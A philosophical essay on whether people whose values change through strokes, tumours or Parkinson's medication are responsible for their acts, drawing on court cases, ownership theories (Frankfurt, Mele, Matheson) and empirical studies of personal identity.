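Carter and Hall's *Parkinson's medication blamed for sexual offences* describes the best-known criminal case, in which a former member of parliament in Tasmania pleaded guilty to having sex with an underage girl. His lawyers argued that pramipexole had given him a compulsive sexual disorder, and said he had gone to prostitutes 506 times in two years. The prosecution accepted the medical evidence. The court gave him a fully suspended ten-month sentence because the drug had caused his behavior and he was unlikely to offend again after stopping it.

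The low risk of another offense is a good reason not to imprison him, but it doesn't affect how much he was to blame. The drug's role in causing his behavior matters to blame only if the drug also reduced his control. The 506 visits suggest that it did, but also that he was able to make appointments and pay for them. The lawyers' argument leaves open whether he knew about the side effect and when he noticed that something was wrong, and tracing depends on both.

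In a British case that Carter and Hall also describe, police found almost 8,000 pornographic images of children on a Parkinson's patient's computer. The court convicted him but gave him an absolute discharge, so he received no punishment, although he had to sign the sex offenders register. He had downloaded one of the images before he began taking the medication. The judge dismissed this as an aberration, but it might have been a sign of an interest he had previously been able to restrain. In that case, the drug weakened his control over an existing desire, which would still be a reason to blame him less.

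Elsewhere, outcomes range from prison to acquittal. In 2021, AFP reports, a French patient who had tortured cats was not held criminally responsible because Requip, a brand of ropinirole, had contributed to his behavior. According to hirado.hu, a Belgian court acquitted a man in a case connected with pedophilia, but a 63-year-old man who sexually abused a seven-year-old girl while taking ropinirole went to prison.

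Some of these differences probably reflect the law rather than the patients. A court may treat the drug as a defense, which can prevent a conviction, or consider it only in sentencing. In the English case *R v Kingston* (1994), a man who had sexually assaulted a boy said he had done so only because he had been secretly drugged. The House of Lords held that this was no defense if he had still intended the act. Under that rule, a patient whose medication weakened his restraint but who still acted intentionally would have to rely on the judge's leniency or plead insanity.

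Patients have also sued the manufacturers. In 2012 an appeal court in Rennes ordered GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes Requip, to pay nearly €200,000 to a French patient who had become addicted to gambling and sex. AFP reports that in March 2026 a French court also held GSK liable for failing to inform a patient who had developed several impulse control disorders. These rulings do not establish that the patients were blameless, because a court can find that a company should have warned a patient without deciding how well he could have resisted the urges.

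### What doctors and drug companies owe

The patient, the doctor and the drug company may each be fully responsible for the patient's losses, just as two people who carelessly leave a gate open may each be fully to blame if a dog escapes. The duties of the patient, doctor and company are still connected, because what each can foresee depends on what the others have said.

The manufacturer is usually the first to know, since doctors and patients report side effects to it from many countries. According to hirado.hu, GSK learned in 2000 about the man who abused the seven-year-old girl, and it included the case in a safety report in 2003. Warnings about increased sexual drive appeared in 2007. The case gave GSK a reason to look for similar ones in 2000, but a single case is weak evidence that a drug causes anything, so it would be unfair to blame GSK for not rewriting its leaflets then. Boehringer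 Ingelheim, which makes pramipexole, says that the British regulator approved its leaflets. That makes the regulator partly responsible for the mistaken word "uncommon", but does not excuse a company that was in a good position to know better.

Doctors can consider what they know about a patient before prescribing these drugs. Valérie Mesnage, a neurologist in Paris, told AFP that the drugs are useful and people shouldn't demonize them, but that she might refuse them to some patients, such as younger men who drink, smoke and already gamble a little. The ANSM asks doctors to inform patients and those close to them whenever they start or renew a prescription, and to ask every time about changes in behavior. Asking every time is important because the compulsions may start long after the first conversation, when a patient can't be expected to remember one sentence from it. *Impulse control disorders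 with the use of dopaminergic agents* (Cornelius, Tippmann-Peikert and colleagues, 2010) found that the compulsions began after nine and a half months on average in restless legs patients. Jean-Michel's began about six years after his diagnosis.

Telling the family is a sensible precaution in case the patient loses insight or starts to hide things. But Wolfschlag and colleagues found that most relatives receive no warning and often have to contact the doctor themselves to get the medication changed.

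A doctor who never asks about gambling is partly to blame for what an unwarned patient loses, which makes the patient easier to excuse. If the doctor asks every six months and the patient lies each time, the patient is mostly to blame, provided he was able to tell the truth. Emma did tell her doctor's practice, on its own form, that she was addicted to gambling and was taking ropinirole. Her doctor seems more to blame than she does for what she lost after that.

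## Whether the new values are the agent's own

Patients like Emma, who gambled while taking ropinirole, had lost some of their control. Suppose instead that a stroke damages the frontal lobes of Martin, a careful accountant, but leaves his self-control intact. Before the stroke, he despised people who gambled with money their families needed. Now he thinks only timid people save. He studies the odds, bets every Friday and loses most of his children's college fund. He would have stopped if he had learned the games were rigged or had needed to steal to keep playing. So he responds to a range of reasons, including some moral ones, and theories of control don't clearly excuse him.

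If Martin has an excuse, it seems to be that the values he acted on were not his own. An ownership condition requires that the values or mechanism behind an act be the agent's own for the agent to be responsible for it. On structural theories, ownership depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together when they act, while on historical theories it also depends on how the person came to have them.

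Real patients are rarely as clear-cut as Martin. The pediatrician who left the door open comes close, because he seemed to see little wrong with what he did, but he had probably lost some restraint too.

### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known structural theory in 1971. People have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want that craving not to move him to act. Frankfurt calls the second desire a second-order volition, meaning a desire about which desire should move one to act. A person identifies with a desire if it moves them to act and they want it to. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who hates his craving and feels that it moves him against his will, and a willing addict, who is just as dependent but glad of it. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be responsible for taking the drug even though the addict could not have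 refrained.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and that it isn't clear why it should have any special authority. He thought this authority belongs to a person's values, meaning what the person judges to be worth doing. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but sees nothing good about doing so.

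Suppose the stroke had given Martin an urge to gamble without changing his old opinion of gambling. He bets, hates himself for it and begs his wife to hide the bank cards. On both theories the urge is not his own. The Virginia schoolteacher, who knew that his conduct was wrong, was probably in a similar position. Pernu and Elzein mention that he had suicidal thoughts when he went to the hospital.

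But disowning a desire isn't enough to excuse acting on it. Plenty of healthy people have affairs and despise themselves for it, and we still blame them. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, notes that critics of structural theories often raise this problem of weak-willed acts. The reluctant gambler's excuse therefore has to come mainly from his lack of control. His self-hatred is instead a reason not to treat the gambling as a sign of what he cares about.

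In the original case, Martin endorses his gambling. He wants to be moved by the desire to bet, and he judges that betting is worthwhile, so the desire is his own on both Frankfurt's theory and Watson's. Oddly, this means that Martin may have an excuse if the stroke changes only what he wants, but not if it also changes what he approves of.

Frankfurt thought that if someone truly identifies with what moves them, it does not matter how they came to identify with it. Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, similarly argues that a person's responsibility depends only on their mental states at the time of the action. Our ordinary reactions give this view some support. When a colleague humiliates an intern because he enjoys it, we resent his cruelty without first asking how he became cruel.

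### Values that bypass a person's judgment

Alfred Mele has argued against structural theories since the 1990s with stories about brainwashing. In one of them, Ann is an extremely productive philosopher and her colleague Beth is not. Psychologists secretly give Beth the same hierarchy of values as Ann and remove any values that compete with it. When Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, she doesn't seem to deserve the same credit as Ann, even though their attitudes are structured in the same way.

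In a darker version from 2013, Beth is exceptionally sweet. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a serial killer, but leave her memories alone. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbor George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she concludes that morality is a system for weaklings. She kills George that afternoon. Many people think she is not responsible for the killing, although she fully endorses it.

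Mele's explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her values. If she had come to admire Chuck by reading his letters, she could have questioned what he wrote at each step, but the psychologists gave her no such chance. In Mele's clearest cases, the victim also can't get rid of the new values afterwards. Mele's condition is negative, since it requires only that the agent lack a certain kind of history.

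John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an act only if they have taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces it. To do this, the person must see themselves as an agent whose choices affect the world, accept that other people may fairly react to those choices with resentment or gratitude, and base these beliefs on evidence. People usually come to do this while growing up, as their parents praise and scold them.

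It is unclear what this implies about Martin. If the stroke gave him a new mechanism, he has not yet taken responsibility for it. But he might be deliberating in the same way as before, guided by different values, and he took responsibility for that way of deliberating decades ago. Fischer and Ravizza need a way to tell one mechanism from another, just as they did in the case of the man with agoraphobia. Mele's condition is easier to apply, and it gives Martin an excuse if the stroke changed his values directly.

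A stroke can also change someone's values indirectly. Stone points out in *Can Personality Improve after a Stroke?* that serious illness often leads people to reconsider their priorities, and that this may have nothing to do with which part of the brain was damaged. He mentions the British broadcaster Andrew Marr, who said his stroke had made him nicer, happier and less self-absorbed. Suppose Martin lay in a hospital bed for a month, thought about how short life is and decided that saving was foolish. The stroke would still have caused his new values, but through his own judgment. A historical theorist would have no reason to excuse him, since the fact that his values changed after a stroke is not enough for an excuse.

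### Whether the act fits the person

Matheson agrees with Mele that people must own their values, but denies that ownership depends on history. He imagines Larry, who goes on stage with a hypnotist hoping to lose his fear of clowns. The hypnotist instead implants a few mental states that will make Larry rob a bank the next day, and ensures that Larry endorses his desire to do it and responds to reasons. Larry still doesn't seem responsible, so Frankfurt's kind of endorsement is not enough. Matheson thinks this is because nothing in Larry's other memories, beliefs, cares or plans makes sense of the robbery.

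Matheson calls this fit *psychological coherence*. To explain it, he imagines an ideal narrator who has access to all of a person's mental states. The person owns an act if the narrator could tell an intelligible story about why they did it, how they believe they became someone who does such things, and where it fits in their plans. The narrator could do this for Harry, who robs banks regularly, even if the hypnotist gave him the final push on one occasion, so Matheson thinks Harry is to blame. Psychological coherence doesn't require consistency, so someone who sometimes wants to give to charity and sometimes doesn't can be responsible both for giving and for refusing.

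His reply to the story of Beth and Chuck depends on the details:

- If Beth keeps her memories, he thinks she would be horrified by her new values, not just surprised. The narrator's story would be a muddle of a kind woman's past and a killer's plans. Beth would not own the killing, and we can explain why without appealing to history.
- If the psychologists also give her false memories that fit her new values, she does own the killing. But she is now so unlike the old Beth that it would be wrong to blame the sweet woman for it if somebody reversed the procedure.
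- If Beth is somehow coherent without false memories, he says the same. We hesitate to blame her because we are still picturing the sweet woman, who for practical purposes is gone.

This account fits how relatives often talk about brain damage. Martin's wife would probably say that gambling is not like him, and on Matheson's view this is evidence that the values behind it are not his own. Matheson's view also improves on Frankfurt's, because it lets us excuse someone whose endorsement changed along with the urge.

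But it gives too much weight to what people believe about their past. Matheson says that Beth would arguably own the killing if the psychologists added just one false memory of something like a religious conversion, because the narrator could then make sense of the change. He compares her to Saint Paul, who was responsible for what he did after his conversion on the road to Damascus. Some patients with frontal damage sincerely remember things that never happened. If Martin wrongly remembered having thought carefully about money in the hospital, it is hard to believe that this mistake would make him responsible for losing the college fund.

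Matheson replies that false memories play the same role as true ones. A witness who wrongly remembers that her attacker had a gun will testify that he had one, and Matheson is right that her memory explains her testimony. But Martin's false memory explains only why his new values seem natural to him. He never assessed those values, although he remembers doing so.

### An agent with no past

A standard objection to historical theories is that someone could be responsible without having any history. In one example, a god instantly creates an adult woman with beliefs, values, plans and apparent memories of a childhood. A minute later she pushes a stranger off a bridge out of spite, understanding what she is doing and approving of it. Matheson compares her to a cake, which normally has to be mixed and baked but would still be a cake if a god made it instantly. Similarly, becoming a responsible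 agent normally takes years, but in principle someone could skip them.

If the woman is responsible, that is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because she has never taken responsibility for anything. It is compatible with Mele's condition, because she had no earlier capacity for judgment that could have been bypassed. But then Mele has to say that this woman is responsible while Beth is not, even if their minds are exactly alike when they act. He can point out that the psychologists took away values that were Beth's own. That certainly wronged Beth, but a structural theorist will say that the murder expresses what she values now just as much.

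Some philosophers doubt that a newly created being would have thoughts at all, since a thought about dogs may depend on past contact with dogs. In a reply that Matheson mentions, David Zimmerman suggests that a creator with a past could pass on the content of its own thoughts. In any case, our intuitions about such a being are probably not very reliable.

The two young adults in Iowa whose brains were damaged in infancy are the closest real cases. They had pasts, but the damage replaced no adult values, and infants can hardly assess values of any kind. They therefore have little or no excuse under Mele's condition. If they do have an excuse, it is that they never properly learned why other people matter, which is a problem of understanding.

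### Whether it matters that a tumor has no intentions

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation for a more ambitious purpose. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he describes four versions of a murder. Each time, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons, endorses his desire to do it, and can respond to reasons. The versions differ in how he came to reason that way:

1. Neuroscientists control his brain by radio and produce his reasoning from moment to moment.
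2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly most of the time.
3. His family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. He is an ordinary man in a world where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens.

Pereboom argues that the radio-controlled Plum is clearly not responsible, and that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one version to the next, because in all of them factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does. He concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either, and that we aren't if our world is like his.

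One could reply that the versions of Plum differ in some important way. The radio-controlled Plum may not really be acting at all, because the neuroscientists do his thinking for him, but the man they programmed at the start of his life does his own thinking. Mele's idea of bypassing doesn't clearly distinguish this man from someone with a very strict upbringing, because neither had a developed capacity for judgment to bypass. Michael McKenna recommends starting with the ordinary Plum, who seems responsible. If there really is no relevant difference between the versions, the programmed Plum is responsible too. Whether we should start from the ordinary Plum or the manipulated one depends on which judgment we are more certain of, and people differ about that.

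Like other general arguments against responsibility, this one gives the schoolteacher no special excuse. For cases of brain damage, the more useful question is why the first two versions of Plum seem innocent. Perhaps they seem so because other people used him for their own ends. If so, the story gives us no reason to excuse someone with a tumor. In reply, Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance, and he thinks Plum still isn't responsible.

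Whether someone caused the change on purpose doesn't seem to affect whether the new values are the agent's own. If a nurse had deliberately caused Martin's stroke to ruin him, she would deserve a great deal of blame, but his values would be no more or less his own than if a blood clot had formed naturally. Blaming her would not make Martin less blameworthy, just as blaming a careless doctor doesn't make a patient less blameworthy, so the lack of a culprit in tumor cases doesn't mean that the patient has to take the blame.

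A manipulator's intentions may still matter indirectly. Someone who wants White dead can study Plum and keep adjusting his brain until Plum will kill her. A tumor has no target, so what a patient does under its influence probably depends more on his existing habits, memories and circumstances. If Martin had hated casinos since childhood, the same stroke might have led him to give all his money to strangers. To that extent, Martin's conduct may reflect him more than Plum's conduct reflects Plum. We would need to know a good deal about someone's earlier life to say how much.

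### Living with new values for years

The review *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* found that such changes are common and tend to last. Martin may live with his new values for thirty years. On Frankfurt's theory, they have been his own since the day he first endorsed them. A simple historical theory implies that they will never be his own, because nothing can change how he got them. Both answers seem wrong, because it is natural to treat Martin's first bet, a week after the stroke, differently from one he places at 70.

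A historical theorist can explain the difference, because a value's history includes more than its origin. Many people are brought up in a religion before they can judge it. If a woman has heard the objections by the age of 40, has known people who left and has decided to stay, her faith is her own. Martin could come to own his values in the same way if he sees what gambling does to his children, argues about it with his wife, meets people who have quit, and still carries on. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he can take responsibility for the way he now makes decisions once he understands it and accepts that others may hold him to account for it.

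Nobody can assess a value without relying on other values, so Martin may use some of his new values to assess others. But his approval of them means little unless he has kept something that could have led him to a different conclusion. If the stroke changed only his attitude to risk and he still loves his children, he has a good reason to reconsider that attitude every time he lets them down. Beth found nothing wrong with Chuck's values, but the psychologists had replaced all her values at once, so she had none left that could have led her to object. Years of experience can therefore make a value someone's own more easily when the brain damage has changed less.

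The damage may also impair the ability to learn from experience. If Martin is like the patients who did badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, he could lose money every Friday for twenty years without ever really testing his values against the results.

*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a man of 40 who had injured his frontal lobes at age nine. He became impulsive, disinhibited and inappropriate in his behavior, though he kept some insight into this. It would be strange to call his adult character foreign to him, since he has never had another. But he may still lack the control to resist his impulses, however long he has had them. Values can become someone's own over time without that person gaining self-control, and responsibility requires both.

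Some people whose behavior worsens after brain damage later improve. *Late recovery from acquired sociopathy in a boy*, by de Oliveira-Souza, Moll and colleagues, describes a gentle, loving and introverted adolescent who became severely antisocial after an injury to the left frontal pole, the very front of the frontal lobe. Nine years later his antisocial behavior was gradually becoming rare, and he was taking more responsibility and caring more for his family. He had also become more extroverted, so he hadn't simply returned to his old self. We can't be sure that he changed by reconsidering his values, because his brain may have partly recovered and teenagers usually become more responsible as they grow up.

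Treatment may give people a better chance to reconsider. The review of traumatic brain injury mentions a program of intensive cognitive retraining and psychotherapy whose participants showed better personality functioning than a control group. If Martin understood what such a program could do and turned it down because he liked how he was, his refusal would be good evidence that his values had become his own. But few systematic studies of treatment exist, so many patients may never get such an offer.

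### Praise for people who improve

If brain damage can excuse bad conduct because the values behind it are not the person's own, it should also reduce the credit for good conduct. Some patients seem to change for the better. *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event* (King and Manzel, 2020) covers 97 patients who had had a stroke, an operation for a benign tumor or a similar event. Relatives or close friends rated the patients' social behavior, irritability, lack of emotion, distress and executive functioning. Improvement in at least one of these areas was most consistently related to damage in the frontal poles on both sides and in a region higher up on the right.

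The patients who improved had been more disturbed beforehand, and the researchers suggest the damage dampened emotions that used to be extreme. This is plausible, but people who start with more problems also have more room to improve. The relatives gave their ratings long after the event, so they had to remember what the patient used to be like. Stone says surveys suggest positive changes are rare, though doctors may overlook them. He thinks a slight increase in apathy might make some people less anxious.

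A person can become happier or easier to live with without becoming morally better. *Positive Emotions from Brain Injury* (Mendez and Parand, 2020) describes a 63-year-old former minister who had suffered from depression and suicidal thoughts. During a crisis in which voices were telling him to kill himself, he began shooting when police arrived, and they shot him in the head. He lost much of his right frontal lobe and served 23 years in prison for attempted murder. His depression went away and never needed treatment again. He joked constantly, told doctors they would never find him miserable, and scored 28 out of 28 on a happiness questionnaire.

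We can be glad for this man, but his good mood doesn't by itself deserve moral praise. He scored in the lowest 1 percent on a test of inhibition, yet he could stop joking for long periods when asked, without any sign of distress. If he stopped because he saw that his jokes were bothering somebody, he would deserve a little credit, whatever had made him so cheerful. Mendez and Parand also note that his happiness might have come from relief that his depression had ended or from no longer having to work as a minister.

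Suppose that Frank, a harsh and short-tempered man, becomes gentle after a stroke. Within a month he is spending every weekend looking after his sick sister because she is lonely and in pain. It would seem mean to tell her that she has no reason to admire him for it. But if Frank deserves praise so soon, it is hard to see why Martin should escape blame for his first bets, since the stroke bypassed Frank's judgment just as much as Martin's change bypassed his.

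Our judgments about these cases may be biased. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that people tend to see morally good changes as revealing someone's true self and bad changes as departures from it. We may therefore be too quick to call Frank's kindness his own and Martin's selfishness a symptom. Mistaken praise also does less harm than mistaken blame, so we have less reason to be careful with praise.

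Susan Wolf's work suggests a better defense of treating the two men differently. She argues that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so deserves praise even if they could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong deserves blame only if they were able to do right. Frank responds to his sister's needs, so he clearly has this ability, wherever he got it. Martin may have lost the ability to give his children's interests their proper weight. That loss would be an excuse even if his new values are his own.

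We would be wrong to admire Frank for overcoming his temper, because the stroke did that for him. A man who still has a terrible temper but controls it at his sister's bedside deserves credit for an effort that Frank didn't have to make. We can still admire Frank's concern for his sister. If he keeps visiting her for years, even on weekends when he would rather stay at home, he will deserve credit for effort too.

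## Whether the changed person is the same person

Relatives often describe a patient with brain damage as a different person, and a lawyer might turn that description into a defense. For the Virginia schoolteacher, the argument would go like this:

1. People are responsible only for what they themselves did.
2. The man who made advances to the girl while a tumor pressed on his brain was not the schoolteacher.
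3. Therefore the schoolteacher is not responsible for the advances.

The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that the man with the tumor was numerically a different person from the schoolteacher. If it means only that the schoolteacher was acting out of character, the argument fails, because people are often responsible for such actions.

Even if the argument works, it can only help someone who has changed back. It moves the blame to another person rather than removing it, so it gives the man with the tumor no excuse while he has the tumor. Martin, the accountant whose stroke made him a gambler, never changes back, so he could not use the argument to disown his bets, though he could use it to disown what the earlier Martin did, such as taking out a mortgage.

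### Three accounts of remaining the same person

On the biological criterion, each of us is a human animal and continues to exist as long as that animal stays alive, whatever happens to its mind. Eric Olson and others point out that we were all once fetuses and that any of us could end up in a permanent vegetative state. Being a person would then be a stage of life, like being a teenager, that one can enter and outlive.

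The main objection to the biological criterion comes from a thought experiment in which surgeons move a thief's cerebrum into another body and keep his old body alive. The recipient wakes up remembering the theft and looking forward to getting away with it. Most people think the recipient is the thief, but on the biological criterion the thief is the unconscious body that stayed behind.

Philosophers usually take Locke's appeal to consciousness to mean that a later person is the same as an earlier one if he remembers what the earlier one thought and did. Thomas Reid replied with a story about a boy who steals apples, becomes an officer and later a general. The officer remembers stealing the apples. The general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the theft. Locke's account implies that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but that the general is not the boy, which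 is impossible.

Derek Parfit's account avoids this problem. He counts these as direct psychological connections between a person at one time and a person at another: memories, intentions that the later person carries out, persisting beliefs, goals and desires, and similarities of character. Two people at different times are *strongly connected* if there are enough of these connections. Parfit suggested that "enough" means at least half as many as hold from one day to the next in almost anyone's life. They are *psychologically continuous* if overlapping chains of strong connectedness link them. The general is continuous with the boy because each day of his life is strongly connected to the next, even though he has few direct connections to the boy.

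According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of this kind also require the continuity to be unique. If one person split into two, both could be continuous with the original, but they could not both be the original, because they would then be the same person as each other.

### Martin on each account

Martin survived his stroke, so he is the same individual on the biological criterion. He remembers his wedding and his years of saving, so he is also the same person on Locke's account.

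To apply Parfit's account, suppose that 1,000 direct connections link an ordinary person on Monday with the same person on Tuesday. Strong connectedness then requires at least 500. Martin's stroke on Monday night destroys 100 connections, all of them values or plans that depended on those values. The other 900 survive. He still speaks English, can fill in a tax return, recognizes his children, believes that Paris is in France and means to phone his sister on Sunday. He is therefore strongly connected to Monday's Martin, and from Tuesday onwards the chain continues as it does for anyone else.

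Nobody knows how to count connections, and values may deserve more weight than beliefs about Paris. But the chain in this example would break only if each lost connection counted more than nine times as much as each surviving one.

The case for identity is even stronger when the change is gradual. The schoolteacher's tumor presumably grew over months, and on any given day he was almost exactly as he had been the day before. Emma and most other patients who took dopamine agonists also changed gradually. On Parfit's account, a series of small changes preserves psychological continuity, however large the total change. A change would end a person's existence only if it were both sudden and enormous.

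Locke's account supports the plea that a different person acted for one patient, who shopped while asleep on pramipexole and remembered nothing afterwards. But we already excuse that patient for having been asleep, so it would be odd to add that somebody else did the shopping.

### What families notice

These accounts treat values as one part of a person's psychology among many, but values may be more important than that. Relatives who say a patient is "not the same person" usually know him well, and may be responding to something the philosophers have underrated.

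In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people recruited through online support groups for patients' families and friends. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behavior, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly impairs muscle control and so provided a comparison. Three quarters of the respondents described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

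The respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. They also answered four questions about identity. These were their average answers:

| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
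| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = deep) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so severity does not explain the differences. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the separate effect of each kind of change. Changes in moral traits such as honesty and loyalty had by far the largest effect. Perceived identity change was 0.73 standard deviations greater for each standard deviation of moral change, with the other factors held constant. Language problems had a small effect, with a standardized coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in less moral traits, such as humor and creativity, had no measurable effect.

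The finding about memory is less certain than the one about morality. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but a sample of 114 can easily miss a moderate effect.

Each respondent supplied all the ratings at once, so we should also be careful about cause and effect. A wife may judge her husband's honesty more harshly because she already feels that she is living with a stranger. Even relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia did not, on average, say that the patient had gone. Their answers about whether he was the same person underneath averaged almost exactly the middle of the scale.

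### Getting worse and getting better

The friends of Phineas Gage who said he was "no longer Gage" had seen him change for the worse. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked whether people would say the same about a change for the better. He randomly assigned 140 people recruited online to two groups. One read about a kind man called Phineas who became cruel after an iron spike went into his head, and the other read about a cruel Phineas who became kind.

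Tobia tried to make sure that participants were thinking about numerical identity by describing two characters, Art and Bart, who disagree about the story. Art thinks Phineas changed but is still the same person. Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and someone else is there now. Participants rated their agreement from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a fairly small but statistically significant difference (*d* = 0.36). Tobia found a similar difference in a second experiment with another 140 people, about a Russian nobleman who loses his youthful ideals.

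This makes it awkward to use Gage as evidence for premise 2. A change from kind to cruel seems no larger than a change from cruel to kind, so if large changes end a person's existence, both should. Tobia suggests that "he is no longer Gage" may be an exaggeration, like "I'm not myself today". Both groups in his study also leaned toward Art's view, so on average people thought Phineas had survived even when he became cruel.

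Vilius Dranseika, commenting on the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, doubted that moral improvement and moral decline seem equally large to people. If people expect others to improve morally as they get older, a decline may strike them as a bigger change. He ran a small pilot study to check, but participants rated both changes so large that he could not detect any difference between them.

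Moral character may not be the crucial factor either. In three studies, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose found that judgments of identity depended directly on whether someone had lost their purpose, not on their morals. If these results are right, Gage's friends may have been reacting partly to the fact that he was no longer a reliable railroad foreman.

In the same Brains Blog discussion, Jennifer Rowe thought the schoolteacher was the same man with "a terrible new behavioral appendage", because he still knew that his conduct was wrong and seemed to want no part of it. She based identity on moral knowledge and responsibility on control. Katrina Sifferd suggested instead that the processes we use to control our desires are more central to who we are than the desires themselves, which would make his loss of restraint a more serious threat to his identity. But it seems better to say that he lost control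 of himself than that he became a different person, since his fear of what he would do next was a fear about his own behavior.

### Changed prisoners and parole

None of these experiments tested whether a change of identity affects responsibility. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz (2019) tried to test this in *Parole and the moral self*. In their first experiment, 120 American adults read about James Wilson, who has served eight years of a ten-year sentence for killing someone with a car. In one version, Wilson's moral values have changed and he can no longer identify with his past behavior. In the other, he still identifies with his old values but has decided that crime is not worth the punishment. Participants said whether he was the same person as when he entered prison and whether he deserved parole.

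In two experiments, Gomez-Lavin and Prinz found that participants were significantly more willing to parole a prisoner whose values had changed. They conclude that people hold someone less responsible for a crime when his moral identity has changed since he committed it.

There are simpler explanations. Participants may have thought the man with new values was less likely to offend again, since someone who avoids crime only because he fears prison may return to it when he thinks he won't be caught. They may also have wanted to reward him for reforming. (The story did not say his new values were better, but most readers would assume so.) Neither reason implies that he was less to blame for the death.

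Gomez-Lavin and Prinz used parole as an indirect measure because of what happened in their pilot studies. When they asked about punishment more directly, participants still wanted to punish the offender even though they judged that his identity had changed substantially. The researchers attribute this to a strong desire for retribution that distorts people's judgment. But it may simply show that people can call someone a different person and still think he should answer for what he did. If so, they aren't using "a different person" in the sense a defense lawyer would need, which is someone who didn't commit the crime.

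### Someone different or someone else

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object in general to research on whether people see a changed person as the same person. They argue that participants who say someone is "not the same person" mean that he is no longer like he used to be. If a man loses his conscience in an accident, no one thinks that his debts disappear or that he needs a new passport.

Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two meanings of "same". *Tas pats* means one and the same, and *toks pats* means the same in kind. Renatas Berniūnas and Dranseika found that when they made this distinction explicit, Lithuanian speakers were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person. Their study concerned memory, not morality, but it shows how much an answer can depend on an ambiguous word.

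People may sometimes mean it literally when they say that someone whose values changed is a different person. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz mention unpublished data in which participants described the change of identity after a change of values as more literal than metaphorical. This is weak evidence, because people also use "literally" to exaggerate.

*The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) looked for better evidence in what people think they owe each other. We have special duties to our mothers because of who they are, and we keep those duties when our mothers change jobs or grow old. So if people think they owe less to someone who has lost his conscience, perhaps they really do think he is a different person.

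In their first study, 290 Americans each imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. In one version both patients then thought and acted as before, in another they lost all their memories, and in a third they lost their moral consciences. When asked which patient was their loved one, 18 percent of participants answered "neither" if nothing else had changed, 32 percent if the patients had lost their memories and 40 percent if they had lost their consciences. Participants then learned that there was only enough medicine to save one patient. If nothing else had changed, 7 percent would save neither, compared with 23 percent if the patients had lost their consciences.

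This may not support the reply, because there are other reasons not to save someone who no longer cares whether people suffer. A person might let him die because he seems dangerous, without doubting who he is.

In the second study, 288 participants said which patient they would take home and care for. The results did not confirm the effect on identity, as participants gave similar identity ratings whether the patient had lost his conscience, lost his memories or not changed psychologically. Yet they thought they had less of a duty to care for him if he had lost either his conscience or his memories. If people's sense of duty can weaken while their judgments about identity stay the same, a weaker sense of duty is poor evidence that they think someone has been replaced.

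Everett and colleagues also question whether we can fully separate identity from similarity. On Parfit's view, the connections that make someone the same person over time include similarities of character. The researchers also suggest that statutes of limitations exist partly because offenders change so much. But Parfit's continuity can survive a great loss of similarity, as in the case of the general. Statutes of limitations also have more ordinary purposes, such as sparing courts from relying on old evidence.

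So the experiments do not establish premise 2. They do show that moral change greatly affects how close people feel to someone, which matters to a patient's wife whether or not the patient is still the same person.

### Answering for what someone else did

Premise 1 may be false, although it seems obvious. Shoemaker (2016), in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*, accepts that people are responsible only for their own acts, but denies that a person must be identical to whoever performed an act in order to own it. Ownership relates a person to an act, whereas identity relates a thing only to itself. If I order my children to smash the valuables in your house, I own what they do. He also thinks that when five people rob a bank together, each of them fully owns the robbery, although none of them is identical to the group that carried it out.

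These examples don't help much with the schoolteacher's case. The parent gave an order and each robber played a part, but if the recovered man were a different person from the man with the tumor, he would have done nothing. Shoemaker's imaginary case of a person who splits in two is more relevant. If I commit a crime and then split, both of the resulting people seem to own the crime, though neither is identical to me. They own it because they inherited the desires and intentions that led to it.

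Shoemaker therefore thinks that ownership of an act depends on whether the values and concerns behind it survive. Someone who loses most of his psychology after a blow to the head may still own an earlier theft if the few values that led to it remain. By contrast, suppose a man gradually slips into a fugue, in which his values and will are radically different, and gradually comes out again. He is psychologically continuous with the man in the fugue because each change was small, but Shoemaker thinks he does not own what that man did.

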